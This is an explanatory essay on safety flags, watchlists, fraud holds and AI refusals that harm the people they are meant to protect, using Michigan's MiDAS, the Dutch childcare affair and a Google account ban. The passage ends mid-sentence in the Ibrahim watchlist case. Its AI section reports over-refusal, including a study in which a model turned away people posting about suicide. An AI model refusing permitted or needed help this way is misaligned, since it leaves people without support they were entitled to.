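# Safety flags and blocklists that cause the harm they are meant to prevent

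## What a safety flag is and how it can do harm

A safety flag is a stored mark or live alert that a person, place, item or request may be dangerous, and it changes how a system treats the thing flagged. Emergency dispatchers keep flags on addresses where someone has threatened a crew. Governments keep them on suspected terrorists, banks put them on odd-looking payments, and companies that run AI models put them on requests for help with weapons. A blocklist is a list of entries that a system automatically refuses or stops.

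These systems exist because the dangers are real. But a flag takes effect before anyone knows whether the danger is present in a particular case, and the response to it can do harm. Medics in Seattle waited outside the home of William Yurek, who was dying of a heart attack, because of a caution note about a previous tenant, according to Fortune's *The family of a 48-year-old father* (2023).

### The parts of a flag

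Flags in very different settings share five parts. The target is the thing marked, and the evidence is whatever led a person or program to think it dangerous. The record stores the mark. The lookup matches it to a live case, such as an incoming call or a ticket booking, and the response is what the system then does.

| Flag | Target | Evidence | Record | Lookup | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
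| Dispatch note | An address | A crew's report of threats or violence | A note in the dispatch system | The address of each new call | Medics wait for police |
| No-fly entry | A person | Reasonable suspicion of terrorism, plus a specific threat | A government watchlist | Name, birth date and other identifiers | The person cannot board |
| Fraud hold | A payment or account | Unusual amount, device or payee | An alert in the bank's system | A check on each new payment | The bank delays or blocks the money |
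| Word filter | A word or phrase | A moderator's view that the word signals abuse | A list of banned terms | A text search of each new post | The site hides or rejects the post |
| AI refusal | A request | Resemblance to harmful requests from training | The model's learned parameters | The model's own reading of the request | The model declines |

In the dispatch row, the evidence concerns a person but the target is a building, so a lookup that works perfectly can still flag the wrong household. The AI row has no entry that a clerk could find and delete, because the "record" is spread through the numbers that make up the model.

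### Refusals, classifiers and agents

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns to refuse dangerous requests during training, when its developers reward it for declining them. It then also refuses new requests that look similar. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one is called over-refusal.

A safety classifier is a separate automated model that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags as dangerous. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes developers filtering a model's inputs and outputs as a further layer behind its training. The user may be able to tell which layer acted. *UniSAFE* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI models, distinguishes refusals written by the model from blocks by the surrounding system, which return an error message or nothing. Some classifiers trigger a fallback,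 in which a less capable model answers the flagged request.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so it can run programs, browse websites or send messages as well as write text. It repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, so a flag can stop it halfway through a task.

### Five ways a flag goes wrong

A wrong entry is one that was false when someone made it. An FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Stanford doctoral student, on the no-fly list by filling in a form incorrectly. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a related error, in which an innocent traveller's identifying details end up in a suspect's record. Correcting the record fixes the problem, but somebody has to notice the error first.

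In a wrong match, the entry may be correct, but the lookup ties it to the wrong person. This happens at airports to people who share a name or birth date with a listed person. Deleting the entry would lift a justified flag from the listed person, so the traveller needs a separate record to prevent the same confusion next time. AI classifiers can make a similar mistake. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks on Fable 5 also cover files, stored memory and web search results, so a passage the user never typed can trigger a block.

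A stale flag may have been right when someone entered it but no longer describes its target, for example because the suspect has cut ties with the group or the violent tenant has moved out. An audit that checks only whether the original evidence justified the entry will not detect that a flag is stale. The usual remedy is an expiry date, on which the flag lapses unless someone reviews and renews it.

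Copies of a flag can cause trouble even when the original is correct. The Threat Screening Center, which maintains the US terrorist watchlist, exports parts of it to other agencies, which use them for decisions on matters such as visas and airport screening. Customs officers keep override records for travellers they have confused with a listed person, and airport security keeps its own Cleared List. A correction has to reach all of these places, and any copy it doesn't reach keeps triggering responses after the original has been removed.

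The remaining failure is a response out of proportion to the evidence, which can happen even when the flag is accurate. A resident may have once shouted at a crew, still live at the address, and have just called an ambulance, but medics could still be wrong to wait outside during a cardiac arrest. The watchlist allows some variation in the response. According to GAO, people on the No Fly List cannot board, while those on the Selectee List can travel after enhanced screening.

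These failures are worth distinguishing because they need different repairs, but they do the most damage in combination. The delay in Yurek's case happened because the entry was out of date and the response it called for was strong. An out-of-date note that only told the crew to stay alert would not have harmed him.

### Injury and inconvenience

Most wrong flags are a nuisance. A traveller spends an extra half hour at security, or a shopper has to try another card. A flag causes the harm it guards against when the response to it produces the kind of injury the system exists to prevent. An emergency service exists to keep people alive, so a safety note that delays a resuscitation causes this kind of harm. So does a fraud hold that makes a customer lose a house purchase, if the loss is as large as a thief would have caused. A person wrongly barred from flying may lose a job, which is serious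 but is not the kind of harm the ban is meant to prevent. The distinction is useful because harms of the same kind can be compared directly, such as lives lost to delay and crew members' lives saved.

The evidence that AI refusals cause harm is less settled. A chatbot that declines to talk about suicide, to avoid assisting it, may turn away someone who is asking for support. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) makes a conceptual argument that an abrupt, scripted cut-off can feel like rejection and leave a distressed user more isolated. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Most of the models hardly ever refused, but the worst, Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini, failed to engage with 21 to 28% of posts, depending on the dataset.

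The team then identified the pattern of activity inside the models that accompanies refusals of ordinary harmful requests. Suppressing that pattern in Phi-4-mini cut its explicit refusals of the suicide and self-harm posts to below 1%, which suggests that a general tendency to refuse harmful requests had also led it to refuse people in distress. But in a sample of Reddit posts weighted towards those it had refused, the share of its replies with at least one risky feature rose from 45% to 71%. A response protocol written with clinicians did much better, lowering risk in 22 of 24 comparisons and reducing refusals in the models that refused most. These results count against the idea that removing a bad flag is enough. An AI judge did all the scoring and no one in crisis took part, so the study shows how a refusal can leave a person without help, but not that anyone was hurt.

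Such harm often goes unrecorded, in part because the people harmed don't know that a flag exists. The lawyer for Yurek's family said that they learned of the list only through their lawsuit, according to KUOW's *Seattle settles lawsuit over 911 'blacklist'*. Even then, the two sides disagreed about Yurek's chances of survival if the medics had gone straight in. The US government's general policy is neither to confirm nor to deny that someone is on the terrorist watchlist, which makes it hard to seek redress, the process by which a flagged person can have the flag checked, corrected or removed. Official records tend to show the heart attack or the missed flight but seldom the flag that contributed to it.

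### Counting the errors

A false positive is a flag on something harmless. A false negative is a real danger that was not flagged. How many of each a system produces depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly dangerous before any flag is applied. The share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous is the system's precision, and it follows from three numbers:

precision = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

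Here b is the base rate, s is the share of dangers the system catches, and f is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. The top line is the dangerous cases that get a flag. The bottom line adds the harmless cases that get one.

A hypothetical bank handles a million payments, of which 1 in 1,000 is fraudulent, so 1,000 are frauds and 999,000 are honest. The bank's system catches 90% of the frauds, flagging 900 and missing 100. It also wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments, which is 9,990. Of the 10,890 flags, 900 are correct, a precision of about 8%.

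In this example 92% of the flags are wrong, although people easily hear "1% false alarms" as "1% of the flags are wrong". If the bank caught every fraud, precision would rise only to 9%, because all the false flags would remain. If it cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead, precision would rise to 47%.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, turns this into a general bound. For a given base rate, the share of flags that are right depends on the ratio of s to f, and for half of them to be right that ratio must be at least (1 − b)/b. The invented bank has a ratio of 90 and would need 999. The paper is about the scores that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence if released before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a score would need a ratio of about 32, and published evaluations suggest that current tools reach 2 to 6. With a ratio of 4 at that base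 rate, roughly one "high risk" label in nine is correct. Rescaling the scores does not help, because it doesn't change the order of the defendants and so doesn't change the ratio.

The invented base rate is plausible. Tocker (2022), in *Virtual Control Group*, uses a set of real European card payments in which 492 of 284,807 transactions, or 0.17%, were fraudulent. A system as good as the invented bank's would have a precision of about 13% on them. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, reports that fraud made up 0.033% of the value of card payments and 0.001% of the value of credit transfers in 2024. Those are shares of money, so they can't be used directly in a formula based on the number of payments, but they give an idea of how rare fraud is.

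The same arithmetic applies when the checker is an AI model. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that verify citations and found that at a base rate of 2%, about 24 of every 25 entries GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble. If 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false alarm rate was more than nine times as high.

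A flag with 8% precision can still be worth using, depending on the response it triggers. If the response is a text message asking the customer to confirm the payment, sending 9,990 unnecessary messages may be acceptable to stop 900 frauds. Freezing 9,990 honest accounts would be harder to justify. Where a single miss could be catastrophic, an operator may knowingly accept many false positives. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, a choice it defends in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

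### What the counts leave out

The formula takes b, s and f as known, but the people who run these systems often don't know them. Tocker, writing from Meta, points out that once a system has blocked a user, nobody can be sure whether that user was bad. An operator could let a sample of flagged cases through to check, but that lets real fraud in. Manual review takes staff and gives noisy answers. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes the same problem at banks, which can never confirm that a blocked account opening would have been fraudulent. If the blocked case then goes into the training data as fraud, any mistake carries over into the next model.

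Detention hides outcomes in the same way, which leads to what Pollanen considers the strongest objection to the bound. The base rate comes from defendants whom judges released. If those detained were more dangerous, the true rate is higher and the flags are better than they look. Pollanen replies that even doubling the rate to 6% would require a ratio of about 16, well above what the tools achieve.

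Successes are just as hard to see, because a fraud that a bank stops leaves no victim and no loss. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking trade body, reports that banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised payment fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take this way. Its case totals exclude failed attempts unless otherwise stated, so a reader who looked only at confirmed cases would miss most of what the defences did. However, the prevented sum is less certain than the stolen sum, because it depends on judging that the blocked payments were fraudulent. Where nobody checks afterwards, the total can include false positives.

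Occasionally the danger is visible. In April 2025, staff at a British bank branch called the police about two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and come back after a demand for £15,000 more. Officers arrested the roofers, who were waiting outside in their van, on suspicion of fraud. Caution notes are rarely tested so clearly. When a crew waits for police and then finds a calm household, the note may have been wrong, or the police may have kept things calm.

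## Deciding when a flag should act, and how strongly: fraud holds

The hypothetical bank's fraud alerts are right about 8% of the time, and decision theory has a short rule for working out which responses that justifies. Let p be the chance that a flagged case is dangerous, C the cost of acting on an innocent case, and L the loss avoided by acting on a guilty one. Acting saves L with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p. It beats doing nothing when p·L is greater than (1 − p)·C, which rearranges to:

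p > C / (C + L)

### The threshold at work

Suppose freezing an account costs an innocent customer £500 on average, in bounced bills and lost time, and saves £2,000 when the payment is fraudulent. The threshold is then 500/2,500, or 20%, and alerts with a precision of 8% fall well short. Freezing all 10,890 flagged accounts would cost honest customers about £5 million and save £1.8 million. If the bank calls the customer instead, at a cost of £5, the threshold drops to 5/2,005, or about 0.25%. Calling the honest customers would cost about £50,000 in total, so the calls are worth making even if they stop only a small part of the fraud.

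The rule compares one response with doing nothing, but a bank usually has several to choose from. If a call stops half the frauds, a freeze saves £1,000 more than a call when there is fraud and costs £495 more when there isn't. Freezing is therefore better than calling only when the probability of fraud is above 495/1,495, or 33%.

The 8% is also an average over alerts of very different quality. Suppose 500 of them show several warning signs at once, such as a new device and a new payee, and 300 of those 500 are frauds. A 60% chance of fraud justifies a freeze. Just under 6% of the other 10,390 alerts are frauds, which is enough to justify a call.

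C, the harm a freeze does to an innocent customer, is the hardest number to estimate, because a few customers suffer far more than the average. In *Property completion delayed by frozen digital bank account* (2026), Loc reported that an Oxfordshire homebuyer's completion was delayed when the digital bank Revolut froze access to a £37,000 deposit for nearly three weeks during a "routine security review". If a freeze would cost an innocent customer £10,000 and save £2,000 from a thief, the threshold for freezing is an 83% chance that the alert is right, and very few alerts are that reliable.

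C also grows with time, so a freeze that was reasonable on its first day may not be on its twentieth. Place (2026) reports in *Frozen or stolen?* that the owner of a precious-metals business in San Diego is suing Bank of America. He says the bank closed his account with about $50,000 inside, that he was still trying to get the money out 18 months later, and that the closure almost ruined his business. This is only his side of an ongoing dispute, but even a bank with good initial grounds would need much stronger evidence to hold the money after 18 months than it needed in the first week.

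### The range of responses

| Response | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inform staff | It costs the customer nothing, and a person who knows more can decide | Staff stop reading the notes, or treat a note as proof |
| Ask for verification | An honest customer can clear the flag in minutes | A scam victim confirms the payment, or an honest customer misses the message |
| Delay one payment | The money is still there to save, and the rest of the account works | An honest customer misses a deadline, or a victim pays through another bank |
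| Freeze the account | A thief who controls the account cannot simply try again | The customer loses access to wages and rent money along with the suspect payment |
| Report to others | A fraudster cannot move on to the next bank | One bank's mistake follows the customer to every other bank |

C rises faster down the table than most people expect. A delay affects one payment, while a freeze affects everything the customer does with the account. A report to other firms outlasts both. In AI systems, switching to a weaker model is a comparable middle step.

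British rules tie the strength of a bank's response to the strength of its evidence. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks, explains this in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). An unusual payment is a reason to make enquiries but is not necessarily suspicious. Before delaying a payment, a bank needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and those grounds need an objective factual basis.

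The FCA's draft included a list of risk factors. Most of the firms that commented on the list wanted it changed or removed, partly because they thought it would push banks to delay any payment that showed a listed factor. Others wanted to keep it to protect legitimate payments. The FCA removed it and left more to the banks' judgement. That makes sense if fraud patterns change faster than guidance does, but it gives customers less to cite when a bank has judged badly.

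### How long a bank may hold a payment

Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), in the version in force from 30 October 2024, a bank has until the end of the next business day after it receives a payment order to establish reasonable grounds for suspicion. It may then hold the money only for as long as it needs to contact the payer or someone else who can help, and not past the end of the fourth business day after receipt. If the order arrives on a Monday, the bank must establish its grounds by the end of Tuesday and can hold the money until the end of Friday at the latest.

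By the end of Tuesday the bank must also tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from them, unless telling them would be unlawful. This flag is well designed in that the evidence has to meet a standard, the response has a single purpose and an end date, and the payer knows what to do about the delay.

The timetable covers individual outgoing payments, not whole accounts, so it would not by itself have ended the three-week suspension in Oxfordshire. Incoming payments and reports under money-laundering law follow separate rules, and the FCA tells banks to assess those duties independently.

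The rules also leave customers with some of the cost of a delay. A bank that delays a payment must cover interest and charges that the customer directly incurs, including a third party's late-payment fee, but not wider losses, such as an investment the customer could not make in time. But since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many victims whom fraudsters trick into sending money.

Including those two liabilities in the rule changes the threshold. If a hold costs an honest customer £500 but the bank pays only £20 of it, while a missed fraud costs the bank the full £2,000, the bank's own threshold is 20/2,020, or about 1%. A bank that counted only its own losses would therefore act on alerts with 8% precision, although its customers would be better off if it did not. Complaints and departing customers raise the bank's costs, but not necessarily by enough to correct this.

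### Closed accounts and shared fraud markers

Financial firms reported ending 45,091 customer relationships over financial crime in 2016/17 and 453,230 in 2024/25, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). The tenfold rise could reflect more crime, better detection or more caution. The totals do not separate criminals from people whom a bank misjudged.

Some of these customers also get a marker in the National Fraud Database, which banks and other firms share through Cifas, a British fraud prevention service. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports that members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year, and prevented £2.4 billion in losses. Nearly three quarters of the cases involved identity fraud or account takeover, where the name on the file may well be the victim's, so the total is not a count of accusations.

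Members do not apply the same standard when they file. Professional Security's *FCA on money mules* describes an FCA review of money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. One firm filed entries on only 6% of the mules whose accounts it closed between January 2022 and September 2023, while some others filed on most of theirs. The standard of proof for an entry includes what the mule knew, so a firm may have good reason to close an account and still not file. But some firms had policies of not filing whole categories of cases, such as those involving customers in certain age groups or losses below a set value. The same conduct can therefore lead to a lasting marker at one bank but not at another, and a real mule whose bank does not file can open an account elsewhere.

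Complaint figures give some idea of both kinds of error, missed fraud and wrongful flags. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, received about 31,300 complaints about fraud and scams in 2025. Around 20,000 came from people who had authorised payments to scammers. One question in these cases is whether the bank should have done more. The ombudsman also hears from "thousands" of people unhappy about a Cifas marker, but gives no exact number.

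The Financial Ombudsman Service's more recent totals are broader. *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases* shows that the service took that many cases of all kinds from April to June 2026 and found for the consumer in 26% of those it closed, or 30% excluding motor finance. *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* shows that current-account complaints fell from 36,200 to 32,900 in the year to March 2026. These include every sort of current-account dispute, so the fall is weak evidence about freezes.

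### The banks' case for delay

Banks can point to many missed frauds. The UK government's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* estimates that there were more than 4 million fraud offences in the year to September 2025, or 45% of all crime. According to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*, UK Finance, the banks' trade body, had "long called for" a power to delay high-risk payments. The minister who announced the power said it would give banks time to "break the fraudster's spell".

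The phrase describes a difficulty with asking the customer. A call works well when a thief has stolen a card, because the owner says the payment isn't theirs. In a scam, the customer made the payment and believes it is legitimate. They may even distrust the caller from the bank, and the ombudsman has to urge people to answer their bank's questions accurately.

Whether a customer's word should release a payment depends on the strength of the alert. Suppose 99% of honest customers confirm a payment when the bank rings, and half the scam victims do too. Among the 500 strongest alerts, 198 honest customers and 150 victims would say that the payment is genuine. A confirmation therefore lowers the chance of fraud only from 60% to 43%. That is still above the 20% threshold for a freeze, so the bank would be right to hold the money even if the customer insists that nothing is wrong. Among the weaker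 alerts, a confirmation lowers the chance to 3%, and the bank should let the payment go.

A refusal may not save the victim either. Firms told the FCA that a customer who trusts the fraudster may pay through another provider, so they wanted to use the delay to talk customers out of paying. The final guidance accepts that the regulations do not prevent this. A good conversation raises L because it may prevent the next payment as well as this one.

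It is harder to establish how many scams the delays stop. UK Finance's figure of £1.68 billion in prevented fraud for 2025 covers unauthorised payments, so it excludes the scams the longer delay was designed to stop. The delays plausibly prevent some scams, and waiting a few days does little harm to most honest customers. But an operator who wants to justify a hold on a house deposit needs a better estimate of L than a national total.

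### When nobody is available to check

A flag may go up at two in the morning, when nobody is on duty to review it. The same rule applies, with C now the harm done by waiting for a review. A system should generally stop if pausing does little harm and the danger is hard to reverse, and carry on if the pause would do the damage. A large transfer to a new payee can usually wait until nine o'clock, and the money may be unrecoverable once sent. But stopping a family's benefits could leave them without food or rent money, while an agency can reclaim an overpayment later.

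An automatic stop also needs a time limit, or a short hold will become a long one when nobody reviews it. Payments have a four-day limit, but some firms asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious when it ran out and had no new evidence. The FCA answered that a delay doesn't change the terms on which a bank can refuse a payment, so the bank has to decide on the evidence it has.

Silence from the flagged person doesn't prove guilt either, though Michigan built a system that treated it as proof. Silence raises the chance of guilt only if guilty people are less likely to reply than innocent ones. Someone who has moved house or stopped checking an old account will also fail to reply.

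### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, on 1 October 2013. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, the system compared unemployment benefits with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, MiDAS divided them equally over the quarter's 13 weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, the formula would assign $500 of earnings to every week, including those without work, and make an honest claim look false.

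MiDAS then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information, and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had a list of answers, including "I needed the money" and that someone else had filed the claim. Choosing either produced a finding of intentional fraud, even if the person had just denied any intent. People who did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, got a fraud finding by default.

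Many people did not know there was anything to answer. The system checked claims going back six years, so it sent notices to people who had stopped claiming and had no reason to log in. Those who had chosen paperless contact received a generic email that did not mention fraud. When letters were returned as undeliverable, MiDAS kept sending mail to the same address.

After a finding, MiDAS issued notices demanding the overpayment, a penalty of two to four times that amount, and interest of 1% a month. People had 30 days to appeal. If they did not appeal or pay, MiDAS started intercepting their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo's bill was $7,095 for the alleged overpayment and $28,380 in penalties. She said she had not known about the questionnaire, although the court noted that someone had opened her online account 22 times between its arrival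 and the finding.

Replying did not always help. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 and protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had hidden nothing, and it declared the findings void. It later returned the money.

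According to the federal court's opinion, a contractor had recommended automation partly to change an agency culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too punitive. The staff were in effect applying the threshold rule: when the penalty is four times the debt, C is high and an official should want strong evidence. Automation removed their hesitation without reducing the penalty.

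The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and official reviews then showed how poor those decisions had been. A first, partial review covered 22,427 cases and overturned 20,965 of them, which is the source of the 93% error rate in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The full review followed in August 2017, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

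| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

Investigators did better than the program alone but were still wrong almost half the time. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the difference in error rates doesn't reliably measure what human review adds. The federal court also found that staff who decided cases used the same logic trees as the software, and a person who follows the program's rules step by step can correct very little.

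The extent of the automation is disputed. The federal court cites an agency estimate that about 14.8% of the findings potentially came from "auto-adjudication", while the state's own review counts nearly two thirds as decided by a computer program. The court remarks that the parties did not use the term consistently, which probably explains much of the difference. Reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply.

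A reversal did not always mean the original flag was baseless. In most of the reversed cases, according to the Talent Investment Agency, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS was thus better at detecting overpayments than fraud. An overpayment justifies asking for the money back, but MiDAS penalized people for deceit. The federal court notes that the system had no programming to determine whether anyone had intended to mislead the agency.

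The rule gives a rough estimate of how large the mistake was. If collecting a deserved penalty was worth as much to the state as an undeserved one cost the person who paid it, then C and L are equal and the threshold is 50%. Only 15% of the computer-decided findings survived, which is well below that threshold.

Michigan had a financial reason to overlook false positives, because its agency collected money from the people it wrongly flagged. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, Michigan Public reported, and legislators took $10 million of it to help balance the budget. A bank, by contrast, risks losing an honest customer when it freezes their account.

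The repayments took years. The Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reports that the state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. The refunds went to nearly 40,000 residents, but about 500 had still not claimed theirs when the governor asked for help finding them, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages over such violations of their constitutional rights. A court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2023, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (2024).

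### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, humans made more of the decisions, and the harm came largely from the size of the response. The Dutch state pays working parents an advance towards childcare, based on their estimates of income and hours, and settles the difference later, so innocent errors are common. After a benefit fraud scandal in 2013, politicians pressed the tax authority, which ran the payments, to be much stricter.

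The tax authority flagged parents in two main ways. A risk model scored applications and sent those with the highest scores to officials for checking. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant held Dutch nationality. It judged this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Investigators also targeted childminding agencies they suspected of fraud and stopped the benefits of parents who used them. In 2017, the National Ombudsman examined one such investigation, involving 232 families, and called the treatment disproportionately harsh. Suspicion of an agency is weak evidence against any one family, and those families lost their benefits before anyone had established what they had done.

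An all-or-nothing rule then made the harm worse. A parent who could not document part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, so someone who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove a €500 contribution might owe all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. The tax authority also refused ordinary instalment plans to parents it classed as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Families were left owing tens of thousands of euros.

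In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and resigned in January 2021. Michigan's reviewers could measure the failure there by counting the findings they reversed. The same count would miss much of the Dutch harm, because the authority had often found a real gap in a parent's paperwork and then demanded many times what the gap was worth.

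### Google's suspension of a whole account

A response can also be too wide. On 28 November 2026, a developer named Noah posted that Google had disabled his account. He had been trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, which had prompted him for an identity check. According to *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026), the notice said the account seemed to belong to a group of accounts used to break Google's policies, and that a bot might have created it. Noah attributed the ban to leaving the account inactive for a long time and then starting a trial.

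Millions of people saw the post, and many developers concluded that they could lose their email and photographs by using Google's AI tools. Google restored the account within a day. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed automated systems that look for hijacked or abused accounts. The company said the suspension had nothing to do with AI use.

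There is a good argument for locking a whole account when someone has hijacked it. A thief with access to an email inbox can reset the passwords to almost everything else, so L is very large. C is also large, because an owner wrongly locked out loses the inbox and the ability to reset those passwords. With both high, the threshold may be near the middle, and an easy test that separates owners from thieves helps more than any adjustment to the alarm.

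As its first change, Google said it would greatly expand verification by text message so that more people could lift a suspension themselves. This moves some cases from a freeze to a request for proof, but it does little for an owner who has lost the phone number. The company is also reviewing its systems to reduce false positives, according to IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026).

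In the second change, to Antigravity's terms of service, Google promises that users who break the tool's rules can lose access only to Antigravity, with a way to appeal and "no impact on your broader Google account" (Sharma, *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*, 2026). This matches the scope of the penalty to the scope of the offence. It would not have helped Noah, though, because according to Google he had not broken those rules.

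A narrow restriction on one service can lead to restrictions on others. Another developer, Ed Andersen, said that weekend that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his Android phone. Because the freeze stopped his advertising income, YouTube suspended his channel from the programme that pays creators. He kept the rest of his Google account.

Google's promise about Antigravity leaves both of these routes open. A false alarm from the anti-hijacking system can still lock someone out of everything. Sharma notes that Noah had a viral post and a direct contact at Google DeepMind, while most people in his position have only the appeal form.

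## Entering a flag and correcting its copies: watchlists and warrant databases

Even a sensible response to a flag does harm if the entry behind it is wrong, and an entry is easiest to correct before other systems have copied it. The US terrorist watchlist, for example, has elaborate rules for adding a person, but its best-documented error began when someone ticked a few wrong boxes on a form.

### The five parts of the watchlist

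The watchlist has five subsets, and a person's subset largely determines how officials treat them. GAO describes the criteria and effects for US citizens and permanent residents:

| Subset | Evidence needed | Typical effects |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Reasonable suspicion, plus a threat to aircraft, the US homeland or US government facilities abroad, or a threat of violent terrorism that the person is able to carry out | Cannot board flights to, from or over the US |
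| Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion, plus criteria that the government keeps secret | Enhanced airport screening, and perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion | The same as for the Selectee List |
| Other Known or Suspected Terrorists | Reasonable suspicion | Permanent residents may lose a citizenship application or be unable to re-enter the country |
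| Watchlist Exceptions | A connection to a known or suspected terrorist, without reasonable suspicion | No access to fast-track airport screening, and closer immigration checks for permanent residents |

Reasonable suspicion means that specific facts, and rational inferences from them, support the judgement that someone is or has been involved in terrorism. A court would need far more to convict. People in the last row don't meet even that standard, so an officer who knows only that someone is "on the watchlist" can't assume that the person is reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism.

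The label has also grown broader. Giaritelli (2026), in *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026*, reports that US border officers are on course to encounter 12,292 known or suspected terrorists in 2026. That is 16 times as many as before, because the government designated drug cartels as terrorist groups. An officer can't tell a cartel's driver from someone planning an attack unless the record gives the group and the suspected conduct.

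### From nomination to listing

Intelligence and federal law enforcement agencies can nominate people for the list. If the suspicion concerns international terrorism, the nomination goes to the National Counterterrorism Center, which stores the name and the supporting intelligence in a classified database called TIDE. Analysts there review the nomination and pass the unclassified identifying details to the Threat Screening Center. Only the FBI handles purely domestic cases, and it sends them straight to the Threat Screening Center, which makes the final decision on both international and domestic nominations.

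Removals go through the same nomination process as additions. Sacco, in *The Terrorist Watchlist*, notes that "nomination" covers any proposed change to a record, including a deletion or a downgrade. A removal therefore usually starts with an agency's request, and agencies have more reason to look for new suspects than to revisit old ones. According to Just Security, an oversight board found that the government "prioritizes acquiring new terrorism information" over reviewing what it already holds.

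The *March 2013 Watchlist Guidance* (2013), a leaked government rulebook since replaced by later editions, describes in detail what an entry needs. An entry must contain enough identifiers, such as names, a birth date, passport numbers or fingerprints, to tell the person apart from others. Records with less identifying information can go into TIDE, but the centre does not normally export them. The nominating agency must state any limits on the reliability of its information, and the original cables or forms stay attached to the TIDE record. A lawyer or designated reviewer must confirm nominations of US citizens and permanent residents. Race, religion or protected speech cannot be the only basis for a nomination.

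A later reviewer needs the source, date, reason and author of an entry, and these rules cover most of that. With the source, the reviewer can check whether anyone has since retracted the information. The reason shows which criterion the evidence was supposed to meet, and the reviewer can put any questions to the author.

The guidance is weakest on the age of information. Information collected 20 years ago can still count as "current" if nothing has superseded it. This works less well for an allegation about someone's conduct than for a date of birth, because an agency that has stopped investigating is unlikely to come across anything that supersedes the allegation.

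The person who enters a flag is not always a government employee. *ICE Expands Watchlist Effort* (Klippenstein, 2026) describes a contractor's advertisement for an analyst who would support the US immigration enforcement agency by nominating people for watchlists and reviewing nominations already submitted. Combining these duties is reasonable as long as someone else reviews the analyst's own nominations.

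A watchlist record can still contain errors after several layers of review. A 2007 Justice Department audit examined 105 records and found that 38% had errors or inconsistencies that the screening centre's own quality checks had missed. One likely reason is that later reviewers see mainly what the nominator wrote, so they cannot tell when a form is complete and plausible but not what the nominator meant.

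### Rahinah Ibrahim and the reversed ticks

Rahinah Ibrahim came from Malaysia to Stanford in 2000 to study for a doctorate in construction engineering. In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, nominated her to several watchlists. The agencies then had no common standard for nominations. Alsup (2014), the trial judge in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, used the nomination form, internal emails and testimony to piece together what happened next.

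The form named the available lists and asked the agent to tick those on which the person should not appear. Kelley misread it and filled it in the opposite way:

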